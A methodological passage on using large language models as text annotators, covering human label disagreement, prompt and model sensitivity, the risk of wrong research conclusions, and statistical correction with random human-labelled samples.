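If the variation is part of the result, the model's output should match the distribution of human labels, meaning the share of people who chose each one. Researchers can ask the model to state these shares, run the prompt many times and count the answers, or use the probabilities of the label tokens. For a yes-or-no question, a simple measure of the distance between people and model is

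distance = |p − q|,

where p is the share of people who answer "yes" and q is the model's share. A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible gap.

For the football reply, p is 0.6. If a model answers "yes" every time, q is 1 and the distance is 0.4. The table compares it with two other models:

| Model's share of "yes" | Majority label | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | right | 0.40 |
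| 70% | right | 0.10 |
| 45% | wrong | 0.15 |

Scoring by majority label marks the model that always answers "yes" as perfect and the model at 45% as wrong, even though the model at 45% gives a much better idea of how people would react.

An average over many texts can hide this failure again. Suppose people are unanimous on 80 texts and split 60 to 40 on another 20. A model that always gives the majority label a share of 100% has a distance of 0 on the unanimous texts and 0.4 on the divided ones, for an average of only 0.08. A model that always gives that label a share of 80% has a distance of 0.2 on every text, so its average is worse even though it is twice as close on the divided texts. Researchers therefore need separate results for divided texts.

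They also need enough annotators for each text. If 80% of a population would answer "yes", five people chosen at random will split three to two in favour of "yes" about 20% of the time. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative distribution requires dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text, far more than most datasets have.

### Do models reproduce the human distribution?

Models trained on majority labels do not automatically learn how people's judgements are distributed. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that BERT's probabilities poorly matched the spread of people's judgements, even on sentence pairs where its top label was right.

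Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) ran an early test of prompting in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*. They used four datasets of offensive, hateful, abusive or sexist language from *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the second Learning with Disagreements competition. They prompted GPT-3.5 to act as an expert annotator who "considers multiple worldviews and cultural nuances" and to give a probability for each label.

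GPT-3.5 tended strongly to predict splits of 80 to 20, in one direction or the other, even though people often agreed completely. In the dataset of abuse directed at chatbots, for example, the annotators were unanimous on 86% of the conversations. The competition's best systems, trained on human labels, came much closer to the human distribution on all four datasets. When Pavlovic and Poesio reduced the distributions to majority labels, at least 91% of GPT-3.5's errors on each dataset were texts it labelled offensive, hateful, abusive or sexist when most annotators had not.

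The prompt may have contributed to the poor match, because the model had to give the probability that a text was offensive, not the share of people who would call it offensive. A model could give a text an 80% probability of being offensive and still predict that nearly everyone would agree on the label.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition of the competition, which covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and inferences between sentences. Fifteen teams took part. They predicted the distribution of labels for each text in one task and each annotator's label in the other. Opt-ICL, an LLM-based system, came first overall in both. Its makers fine-tuned a language model and then filled the prompt with as many of an annotator's past labels as possible. To predict a distribution, the system predicted each annotator's label and combined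 the results.

For irony, the competition used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps for all labels and is therefore twice |p − q| when there are two. Opt-ICL scored 0.422, while a program that ignored the text and always predicted the most common distribution in the training data scored 0.518. Opt-ICL's estimate of the share of people who saw irony was therefore off by an average of 21 percentage points, compared with 26 for the other program.

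The gains were larger on the other datasets, but some of the conditions were unusually favourable. The same four people had labelled all the paraphrases and inferences and explained their choices in writing. The three leading systems used these explanations, which a project with new texts would not have. Leonardelli and colleagues also point out that every annotator in the test data had appeared in the training data, so the results do not show how well a system would predict the labels of new annotators.

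### What reasoning changes

Considering several readings before answering might help a model represent disagreement, but the evidence depends on what kind of reasoning researchers compare. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which developers train on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. Each reasoning model shared an underlying model with its chat counterpart, and sizes ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

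In tasks on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, the models had to state what percentage of people would choose a label. For each dataset, Ni and colleagues made a separate set of 200 texts on which at least a third of annotators had disagreed with the majority. These are the average distances on those texts, with no examples in the prompt. The last column is for ModernBERT, a small model that the researchers fine-tuned on thousands of distributions of human labels.

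| | Chat models, direct answer | Chat models, with reasoning | Reasoning models | Fine-tuned small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot preferences | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 | 0.094 |
| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 | 0.246 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 | 0.148 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 | 0.153 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 | 0.138 |

Asking a chat model to reason first brought its answers closer to people's on all five datasets. Reasoning models did worse than chat models asked to reason first, and making the reasoning models reason for longer rarely helped. On randomly chosen texts, where most people agree, the reasoning models had no clear advantage or disadvantage.

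Every LLM average in the table is worse than the result of a program that would always answer "50%". The human share on these texts always lies between one third and two thirds, so that program's distance would be at most 0.167. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models had no information that the researchers had selected divided texts, but it shows how often the models predicted a consensus that did not exist.

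Ni and colleagues read 40 examples on which a reasoning model and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. The prompt contained both the annotation guidelines and an instruction to consider disagreement. In 85% of cases, the reasoning model focused on the guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the chat model took people's different backgrounds into account. In effect, the reasoning model treated a descriptive question as a prescriptive one.

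Running an LLM annotator several times is a poor way to find out how divided people would be. In 98% of comparisons on the divided texts, the percentages that models gave were closer to the human distribution than counts of ten repeated answers. The task in each repeated prompt was to give the most likely human label, so a model that did this well would give the majority label every time.

Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a more favourable conclusion about reasoning models in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested seven open models on three collections of inference problems, each problem labelled by 100 people, and compared the probabilities of the possible answers before and after the model wrote its reasoning. In 19 of 21 comparisons, the probabilities were closer to the distribution of human labels after the reasoning.

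These findings are compatible with Ni and colleagues' results, because a reasoning model can improve when it reasons and still do worse than a chat model with different training. The studies also obtained the distributions differently, one from stated percentages and the other from token probabilities.

Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning that another had written. Models given the same reasoning nearly always chose the same top answer, and the source of the reasoning accounted for about 99% of the differences in accuracy. But it accounted for only 9% to 22% of the differences in how closely the models' probabilities matched the distribution of people's answers, while the model that answered accounted for 68% to 83%. A likely reason is that written reasoning usually ends with a conclusion, from which the next model can learn which answer to prefer but not how many people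 would prefer another.

In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), pooling the answers of all the models brought them closer to the human distribution, but they still did not match it as well as people matched one another. In the same study, Gemini 3 wrote longer reasoning about items on which people's answers varied more (correlation 0.50). Reasoning length might therefore help a project find texts that people should check, even when the model's label gives no sign of disagreement.

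### Prompting for a particular group's view

Some disagreement is related to annotators' backgrounds. Röttger and colleagues cite studies in which non-Black annotators were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate random social media comments as toxic. Disagreement also varies by subject. In a survey across eight countries, views on sexually explicit language varied widely, but people in all eight considered support for mass murder very harmful.

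In persona prompting, a researcher tries to reproduce differences between groups of readers by telling the model to answer as a member of one group, such as a woman over 70. The researcher then repeats the prompt with other personas and compares or combines the labels. But if the model gives one fixed answer per persona, the labels still hide disagreement within each group. For example, the model might answer "yes" for every older woman when 30% of older women would answer "no". Researchers can avoid this by asking the model what share of the group would choose each label, though they still have to check those shares against labels from real members of the group.

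The 2025 competition provides some evidence on whether such descriptions help. Opt-ICL's prompts included annotators' demographic details as well as their past labels. The past labels greatly improved its predictions, but the demographic details made almost no difference. Another team's system, which used the older RoBERTa model, benefited from demographic information, especially nationality and ethnicity. Neither result directly tests persona prompting, because Opt-ICL also had the past labels and the RoBERTa system learned from training data what each group tended to choose.

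Demographic details can be useless for predicting individuals' labels even when groups differ a lot. Suppose 70% of women and 50% of men find the football reply hateful, and a panel has equal numbers of each. A program that predicts "yes" for everyone is correct 60% of the time. A program given each person's sex is correct for 70% of the women and 50% of the men, whichever answer it predicts for the men, so it also averages 60%. A person's past labels can improve the predictions because they show how that person judges such texts.

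The group difference still affects the distribution, since an all-female panel would give 70% and an all-male panel 50%. Anyone who reports how "people" react to a text therefore has to specify which people, whether the reactions come from annotators or personas.

### Should a project keep the variation?

The argument for one stable rule is strongest when a label leads to a decision. A social media company has to remove a post or leave it up, and its users can reasonably expect it to treat similar posts the same way. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) therefore recommends prescriptive guidelines for building a moderation system. Röttger and colleagues add that written rules make the company's choice visible, so people can criticise it. Researchers who count protests also have reason to want one rule, because a change in the coders' views should not look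 like a change in the number of protests.

A stable rule still reflects someone's choice. If a company decides that jokes about grandmothers and knitting are harmless, its labels may be consistent without reflecting the views of the people the jokes target. Röttger and colleagues warn that a rule can exclude minority views unless marginalised people help write it. Guidelines also never cover every case, so annotators still need some personal judgement.

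Those who want to keep the variation argue that it is a fact about language and its readers. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) describes disagreement as an intrinsic property of populations, and Pavlick and Kwiatkowski want researchers to score models on the full distribution of human judgements. On this view, a model is wrong to be certain about a sentence that divides readers, even if its answer matches the majority.

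A distribution of labels can also include mistakes. If one person in ten clicked the wrong button, a model that predicted a 90 to 10 split would reproduce the mistake. One of the 2025 competition's datasets came from a project that tried to separate mistakes from real differences in reading. Four annotators labelled each pair of sentences and explained their choices, then later judged whether each explanation was valid. A minority label with a convincing explanation is good evidence of a second reading, while one that its own annotator later rejects is probably an error.

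Another approach looks for the source of the disagreement in the text. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) proposes writing out each meaning of an ambiguous sentence and classifying each one separately. People who disagreed about the original sentence might then agree about every version. This would suit a project that needs one rule, but it cannot help when people understand an insult the same way but disagree about how much it matters.

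Imamovic and colleagues let their students label a sentence "ambiguous" when it fitted more than one category. This label records that one reader saw two meanings, but it can't replace a distribution of labels across readers, because two readers who each see a single, different meaning have no reason to use it.

It is sensible to keep every coder's label, because researchers can compute a majority label later but cannot use it to recover how the coders split. But the saved labels are only answers to the question the coders were asked. If the guidelines required them to disregard their own feelings, their disagreements can show where the rule is unclear, but not how the public would react.

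## How wording and model choice change results, and how human labels correct them

An LLM annotator may label the same texts differently if researchers replace a word in the prompt with a synonym, change the prompt's layout or switch models. These differences may also change a study's conclusion. Researchers can correct much of the resulting error if people label a random sample of the texts.

### The same rule in different words

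In *Testing the Reliability of ChatGPT for Text Annotation and Classification*, Reiss (2023) had gpt-3.5-turbo classify 234 German website texts as news or not news. He wrote ten instructions for the same basic task and ran each one ten times on every text at each of two temperatures, for a total of 46,800 prompts.

Reiss then treated each instruction as a separate coder and compared them in pairs. Over the 45 pairs, alpha averaged 0.43 and ranged from 0.24 to 0.70. Wording does not explain all of this disagreement, because one instruction was a long adaptation of the original codebook while the others were much shorter, and half of the labels came from the higher temperature, at which even repeated runs of the same prompt often disagreed. But two of the instructions were identical except that one used "classify" and "classification" where the other used "rate" and "rating", and their alpha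 did not exceed 0.6 even when Reiss took the most common label from ten runs.

At the lower temperature, repeated runs of one prompt had an alpha above 0.9. A researcher who tested only repeated runs would have seen stable labels and missed that a different verb in the prompt would change many of them. Reiss also tried some of the least consistent prompts on GPT-4, which gave much more consistent answers.

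Formatting can also affect results, although it carries no information about the category. Sclar and colleagues compared 320 prompt formats in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023). According to Mamaev and colleagues, accuracy differed by up to 56 percentage points between formats.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Some of these differences may come from how researchers score answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (*Flaw or Artifact?*, 2025) tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each. The usual way to score multiple-choice questions is to compare the probabilities of the answer options, which can count a model as wrong when a template leads the model to phrase the right answer differently.

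With this method, the accuracy of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model on one set of science questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Hua and colleagues then let the model write its answer and had a second language model judge whether it meant the same as the correct one. The standard deviation fell to 0.005. On mathematics problems, a carefully written program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's, so better answer matching may be enough to make results stable.

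Individual answers can change with the template even when accuracy stays stable. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions, and a mix of right and wrong for the other 27%.

These were questions with known answers rather than texts to label from a codebook. In Mamaev and colleagues' paraphrase control, the model chose from three fixed labels and failed requests counted as missing data, yet rewording a definition still changed between 1.4% and 22.2% of the labels. Poor scoring therefore exaggerates the effect of wording but does not account for all of it.

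### Which texts change labels

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether unstable labels cluster on the texts that people find hard. Their prompts had six optional parts, including a role for the model, a definition, classification rules and a request to reason step by step. They ran all 64 combinations of these parts on seven open models. They also ran the full prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.

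The first two columns of figures cover the seven more reliable tasks and give the probability that two randomly chosen prompts produce different labels. The last two cover all 14 tasks and give the share of texts whose label changed at least once in ten runs.

| | Prompts, people agreed | Prompts, people disagreed | Runs, people agreed | Runs, people disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.1% | 16.5% | 11.2% | 40.6% |
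| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4% | 18.1% | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.8% | 15.7% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5.3% | 16.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.6% | 17.3% | 11.9% | 15.0% |

For every model in the table except Mistral-7B, changing the prompt had a much larger effect on texts that people disagreed about than on other texts. Repeated runs were a less dependable way to identify these texts. Qwen2.5-7B almost never changed its label between runs, even on texts where a different prompt would often have changed it.

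These 64 prompts differed in content as well as wording. The classification rules helped most, raising average agreement with people by about 3 percentage points. A role instruction added about 1 point, and the definition and the request to reason each added less than 1 point. So a project has more to gain from writing explicit rules than from searching for the best phrasing.

Combining models also helps somewhat. On average, alpha with individual people was 0.07 higher for a majority vote among the models than for a single model.

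### From changed labels to changed conclusions

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model and prompt changes a study's conclusion, such as whether one party talks about immigration more than another. A few changed labels may not affect such a conclusion. The researchers had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from 21 social science datasets, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels.

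Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each about whether a category is more common in one group of texts than in another. One example is whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. About half of the groupings used information that came with the data, such as the party or the author's sex, and the rest used keywords. For each hypothesis, they ran one regression with the human labels and one with each set of model labels, using the usual 5% significance threshold.

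The model's labels could lead to the wrong conclusion in three ways. They could show a significant difference where the human labels showed none, miss a difference that the human labels showed, or show a significant difference in the opposite direction. Baumann and colleagues combined the rates of these errors into an overall risk:

risk = (false differences + missed differences + reversed differences) ÷ 2.

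The sum is divided by 2 to average the error rates in two situations. For GPT-4o, 26.3% of conclusions were wrong when the human labels showed no difference, and 36.0% were wrong when they showed one (31.7% missed the difference and 4.3% reversed it), which averages to about 31%.

| | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
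| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

Larger models missed fewer real differences but produced false ones about as often as the smallest model. Random labels produced far fewer false differences, so the models' false differences must come largely from systematic errors rather than noise.

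A small systematic error in a model's labels can make two groups appear to differ when they do not. Suppose a researcher compares 1,000 tweets that mention Donald Trump with 1,000 that do not, and 15% of each group describe content moderation as a problem. A model labels every tweet correctly except 40 in the Trump group, which it wrongly counts as describing a problem. Its accuracy is 98%, but the measured shares are 19% and 15%, and a standard test finds a significant difference (p is about 0.02).

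If a model makes errors at the same rates in two groups, the measured difference between them will be smaller than the real one. For example, if it finds 80% of the true cases in each group and wrongly marks 10% of the rest, a true gap of 10 percentage points appears as a gap of 7 points, which is easier to miss.

High accuracy reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion but doesn't eliminate it. In one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion about half the time. The size of an effect was even less reliable than its direction. When GPT-4o's labels correctly showed a significant difference, the estimated size was within 10% of the size estimated from human labels in only 2.7% of cases.

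### How far to trust these error rates

Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as the truth. Removing those texts probably made the tasks easier than they would be with a real collection. Two human teams would sometimes have reached different conclusions, especially where p was close to 0.05, but nobody knows how often because no second team labelled the texts. Errors with model labels were also most common near 0.05, with a false positive rate of nearly 70% when the human labels gave a p-value just above that threshold.

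Removing the disagreements also weakens the study's finding that model labels were no more reliable on tasks where people agreed more. On many tasks, people agreed perfectly on the remaining labels, which leaves little variation in agreement to compare.

All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Among the models tested, increasing size helped less as models grew. The overall risk fell by nearly 14 points from Llama models with 1 billion parameters to those with 8 billion, but by only 5 points from 8 billion to 70 billion.

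### Choosing a prompt after seeing the result

Baumann and colleagues use "LLM hacking" to mean any wrong conclusion, intended or not, that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings. A dishonest researcher could try many combinations of these and report the one that gives the desired result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination produced a false difference. For hypotheses with a real difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%.

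These figures are so high partly because 18 models with five prompts each give 90 chances to find a false difference. Random labels produce one 8% of the time, so the probability of at least one among 90 independent sets of random labels would be 1 − 0.92^90, or more than 99.9%. The figures therefore show the risk of choosing among results, but are weak evidence about the quality of any one set of labels. Even with only the seven best models, a false difference was still possible for 69.7% of the hypotheses.

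Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers commit to their models and prompts before the analysis and report the result for every combination they tried. Readers can then see whether a finding holds under most of them or only one. But if the models share a systematic error, every combination may give the same wrong answer.

### Correcting a share with a random sample

Two related methods, both introduced in 2023, use human labels to remove such errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference, and Egami and colleagues introduced design-based supervised learning. In both methods, the model labels the whole collection and people label a random sample of it. Researchers then measure the model's error on the sample and subtract it from the result for the whole collection.

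For the share of texts in a category, the estimate is

corrected share = model's share in all texts + (people's share in the sample − model's share in the sample).

Suppose a model labels 100,000 news reports and marks 20% of them as protests. In a random sample of 1,000 of these reports, people mark 14% and the model marks 19%. The model's share is 5 percentage points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the whole collection is 20% + (14% − 19%) = 15%.

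People marked 14% of the reports in the sample. The model marked 19% of the sample and 20% of the whole collection, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly smaller share of protests. The estimate therefore adds 1 point to the 14%, giving 15%.

Design-based supervised learning, in its simplest form, gives the same answer by correcting the labels one by one. Let Ŷᵢ be the model's label for report i (1 for a protest and 0 otherwise), Yᵢ the human label, Sᵢ an indicator that is 1 if the report is in the sample, and πᵢ the probability of sampling it. The corrected value is

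Ŷᵢ + (Sᵢ ÷ πᵢ)(Yᵢ − Ŷᵢ).

A report outside the sample keeps the model's label. Here πᵢ is 0.01, so each sampled report stands for 100 reports, and an error found in it counts 100 times. If the model marked a sampled report as a protest and a person did not, its corrected value is 1 + 100 × (0 − 1), or −99. Such a value makes no sense as a label for a single report, but averaging the corrected values over the whole collection gives a sensible estimate. The model marked 20,000 reports as protests and marked 50 too many in the sample, so the corrected values add up to 20,000 − 100 × 50 = 15,000, which is 15% of the collection. Researchers can use the same corrected values in a regression.

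The correction also makes the choice of prompt less important. If a second prompt led the model to mark 30% of all reports and 29% of the sample, the corrected share would again be 30% + (14% − 29%) = 15%. A worse prompt usually makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it up or down.

### What the correction assumes

Above all, the human labels must measure the intended category. If the project means to count strikes but its coders leave them out, the 15% estimates what those coders would have marked and will omit strikes however large the sample is. The incomplete definition in Halterman and Keith's simulation caused the same problem.

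The sample must also be random, and every text must have a known, nonzero probability of selection. These probabilities can differ. For example, a project could sample 5% of the reports that the model marked as protests and 0.5% of the others, then count each error in the first group 20 times and each error in the second 200 times. But if coders skipped long reports, researchers could not estimate the model's errors on them. If researchers had already used the sample to improve the prompt, the model would probably make fewer errors on it than on other texts, and the correction would be too small.

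The methods also assume that a person can determine a sampled text's true label by reading it. Mamaev and colleagues point out that this assumption fails when the text omits a fact that the definition requires.

### What the correction costs

The uncorrected estimate of 20% looks very precise. If the 100,000 reports are a random sample of a larger body of news, its 95% margin of error is only about a quarter of a percentage point, but the estimate is wrong by 5 points or so. The precision of the corrected estimate depends mainly on the 1,000 human labels and on how often the model disagrees with them:

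| Method | Disagreements in the sample | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | not used | 14% | ±2.1 points |
| Corrected model labels | 50 | 15% | ±1.3 points |
| Corrected model labels | 90 | 15% | ±1.8 points |
| Corrected model labels | 150 | 15% | ±2.4 points |

If the model and the person disagree on 50 reports, all marked only by the model, the model's labels add useful information. If they disagree on 150 reports, with 100 marked only by the model and 50 only by the person, the model's labels add more noise than information, and the researchers would do better to use the human labels alone.

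A weight on the model's contribution can prevent this. The estimate then becomes 14% + λ × (20% − 19%), where λ is the weight. A λ of 1 gives the full correction, and a λ of 0 gives the human labels alone. Confidence-driven inference, another method that Baumann and colleagues tested, learns such a weight from the data. It also has people label more of the texts that the model is likely to have mislabelled.

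Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using human labels. Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available helped little. When there was no real difference, 30% to 38% of tests still found one. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced this rate to about 10%. Confidence-driven inference, with the same number of human labels, reduced it to the intended 5%.

Correction also greatly increased the rate of missed differences, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. It widens the margins of error, so a small but real difference may no longer be distinguishable from zero. Baumann and colleagues therefore suggest correction, or human labels alone, for claims of a new discovery, where a false positive does the most harm. They suggest the uncorrected mixture when missing a real effect would be worse, as in some replications, but this is risky because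 the mixture often produced false differences.

The lowest overall risk, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels alone. This result may not apply to much larger projects. Baumann and colleagues' collections contained at most about 10,000 texts, and the human sample could make up as much as 70% of a collection. A thousand labels cover almost half of a collection of 2,200 texts, so they will often lead to the same conclusion as labelling all of it. In a collection of a million texts, a full set of accurate labels could show much smaller differences, many of which would not be detectable in a sample of 1,000.

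Researchers can also use the human sample to choose a model. Picking the model that did best on the sample lowered the overall risk by about 4 points compared with always using GPT-4o. Collecting more human labels lowered it much more.

### Bounds for texts with no single right label

Some texts have no true label to sample, because the rule allows more than one reading. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the range of results that the defensible readings allow. Let Aᵢ be 1 if text i is undecided and 0 if it is clear, and let Ŷᵢ be its label, which they assume is correct for clear texts. For N texts, the bounds are

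lower bound = (1 ÷ N) Σᵢ (1 − Aᵢ)Ŷᵢ

upper bound = lower bound + (1 ÷ N) Σᵢ Aᵢ.

Counting every undecided text as negative gives the lower bound on the share of positives, and counting every one as positive gives the upper bound. If 100 texts include 20 clear positives, 70 clear negatives and 10 undecided texts, the share lies between 20% and 30%.

Nobody can check every text in a large collection for ambiguity, so Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement between models as a first estimate and correct it with a random sample that people have reviewed. The calculation is like the one for protests. Suppose the models disagree strongly on 12% of all texts. In the sample, they disagree strongly on 13%, but reviewers judge only 10% to be undecided. The corrected share of undecided texts is 12% + (10% − 13%) = 9%, so the bounds are 9 points apart.

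If reviewers mark a clear text as undecided, the range becomes wider than necessary, but if they overlook an undecided text, the range can become too narrow to include every defensible result. Nakamura and colleagues therefore advise reviewers to mark a text as undecided whenever they cannot rule out another reasonable label.

Even a small share of undecided texts can make it unclear which of two groups has more positives. Suppose a study has 100 speeches from each of two countries, with 30 clear positives in the first, 25 in the second, and 10 undecided speeches in each. If all the undecided speeches from the first country count as positive and none from the second do, the first leads by 15 points (40 − 25). In the opposite case, the second leads by 5 points (35 − 30). These bounds do not establish which country has more positives, but they are cautious because they allow the two countries'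 undecided speeches to be treated in opposite ways. If all 20 were treated alike, the first country would lead by 5 points.

Nakamura and colleagues applied the method to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security threat at the United Nations. They reviewed a random sample of 200 passages from speeches and found 24 undecided cases. One of these called climate change a grave threat to human survival but did not mention the Security Council, and the definition did not make clear whether that counted as describing a security threat. Seven models labelled all 4,525 passages.

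The ordinary regression and design-based supervised learning both produced much narrower ranges than the bounds because they used a single label for each passage. The bounds showed that other reasonable labels for the undecided passages could reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

Design-based supervised learning can handle disagreement between experts by taking a vote and adding their disagreement to the uncertainty of the estimate. Nakamura and colleagues consider this suitable when a text has one true label and the experts are unsure what it is. If a text has two legitimate readings, the result depends on how much weight each one gets, and a vote among the available experts is only one way to set the weights.

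When many texts are undecided, the bounds may be too wide to be useful, as they would be with a range like the 9.1% to 72.3% in Gemma's count of protests. Labelling more texts under the same definition would not narrow the bounds.

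## When large labelled datasets are still used

The human labels that correct a language model's errors can also train a classifier, as they did for GLOCON. On many tasks, classifiers trained on human labels are still more accurate than prompted models. Other projects train a small classifier on labels that a language model produced, or use a model that reads a written policy every time it labels a text. People's labels define the category in the first case, a language model's reading of a prompt defines it in the second, and a policy that anyone can edit defines it in the third.

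### Classifiers trained on human labels

*Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared small fine-tuned models with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on four tasks, and a fine-tuned model did best on each task. When judging the tone of newspaper coverage of the US economy, the best fine-tuned models were right 92% of the time and GPT-4 87%. The gap was much larger for tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, where the best fine-tuned model was right 94% of the time and the best prompted model 61%.

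The prompts explain part of this. The Kavanaugh prompt didn't mention Kavanaugh, so the models had to infer what each tweet's stance was about. In a task on nationalist parties' views of the European Union, the middle category, which contained about 83% of the texts, covered criticism of policies and demands for reform, but the prompt labelled it "Pro-Leave demands". In a third task, the prompted models correctly judged whether a text was angry only 15% to 20% of the time. Reversing all their answers would have raised their accuracy to at least 80%, which looks more like a mix-up of labels than an inability to recognise anger. The study therefore supports the claim that training examples can supply what a prompt leaves out more strongly than the claim that small models are better at classification.

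The number of labels needed was modest. Bucher and Martini found that accuracy began to level off between 200 and 500 training labels. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, found that small models needed about 100 labels on average to match general ones, and considerably more for tasks with two categories.

More recent comparisons suggest that the type of task matters a great deal. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, trained three models of the BERT family on four standard datasets and compared them with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These are the macro F1 scores, in percent:

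| | Training labels | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 25,000 | 94.8 | 96.5 |
| Sentiment of short phrases | 47,144 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| News topics (4) | 120,000 | 94.6 | 91.4 |
| Encyclopedia categories (14) | 560,000 | 99.4 | 98.8 |

All four datasets are old and public, so the prompted models may have been trained on some of the answers. But *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) reports a similar division. Many prompted models matched or beat a fine-tuned one on sentiment, while fine-tuned models beat most prompted ones on genre and topic, where the labels depend on specific guidelines. In *Small or Large?*, Gondara and Sayle (2025) also found that small fine-tuned models consistently beat a zero-shot LLM at classifying specialised documents, in this case pathology reports from a cancer registry.

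### Which trained classifiers a prompt can replace

*Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Šuppa and Kopčan replaced the classifiers from 24 published papers with Jev, a commercial model that receives a text, a question and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. They wrote the questions from the papers' own prompts, guidelines and label definitions. Without any training labels, Jev beat the published score or came within half a point of it on 12 of 46 test sets.

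Jev matched the original method on only four of the 38 test sets where that method had learned from the paper's own labels, but on all eight of the others. It matched on five of the six yes-or-no tasks and on none of the five tasks with more than 300 possible labels. Šuppa and Kopčan deliberately chose many hard cases, so the total of 12 matches out of 46 is not an estimate of how often a prompt would be enough in general.

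They also looked for the main cause of each of the 34 shortfalls. An LLM drafted the diagnoses and one researcher checked them. In 18 cases, the cause was a convention not given in the label name. In a collection of hateful posts, for example, annotators had used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups and the supremacy of the writer's own group. The label applied to 150 test posts, but Jev, which took the name literally, gave it to only 85.

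A classifier can learn such a convention from the labels even if nobody wrote it down. This makes the classifier more accurate, but leaves the convention in a form that nobody can read. Adding sentences that stated conventions raised Jev's scores by only 2.5 points on average, compared with 14.4 points for a fuller revision of the questions.

That revision used labelled data. An LLM proposed new questions, and a small statistical model learned how to turn Jev's answers into labels. Šuppa and Kopčan compared this with fine-tuning on the same 500 training labels, in 13 set-ups where Jev had fallen short. They measured how much of the shortfall each method removed:

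share of gap closed = (new score − prompt-only score) ÷ (paper's score − prompt-only score).

On one set of social media posts, Jev scored 60.7 with the original question and 77.0 with the revised ones, and the paper's method scored 81.2. The revision therefore closed 16.3 ÷ 20.5, or about 80%, of the gap. These are the medians for all 13 set-ups:

| | Share of gap closed | Typical cost to build |
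|---|---|---|
| Adjusting Jev's probabilities | 23% | $0.04 |
| Adjustment and revised questions | 72% | $1.66 |
| Fine-tuning a small model | 59% | 0.37 hours on a graphics processor |
| Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 1.03 hours on a graphics processor |

Šuppa and Kopčan developed the revision method on eight of the set-ups, including their test data, which could have inflated its results. But the median was also 72% on the five set-ups they added afterwards. All the methods except the simple adjustment also needed several hundred labels to choose between versions, so the real total was between 876 and 1,500 labels.

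Fine-tuning was still the most accurate option, but the best model to fine-tune was a large language model instead of a descendant of BERT. The revised questions are also less like a definition than they seem, because the search kept a question if Jev's answers helped separate the labels, even if those answers were wrong. Part of the category's meaning therefore ended up in the statistical model. Higher accuracy after fine-tuning also does not imply that a model follows the rule more closely, since Mishra and colleagues found that fine-tuning strengthened the original labels without generally raising adherence to the definition.

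### Training on labels from a language model

A project that cannot afford thousands of human labels can have an LLM produce them. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, tested this on 14 social science tasks, using data from password-protected archives so that GPT-4 was unlikely to have seen the labels in training. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-4 labels 250 texts that already have human labels. The researchers read the disagreements and revise the prompt once or twice.
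2. GPT-4 labels another 1,000 texts with the revised prompt.
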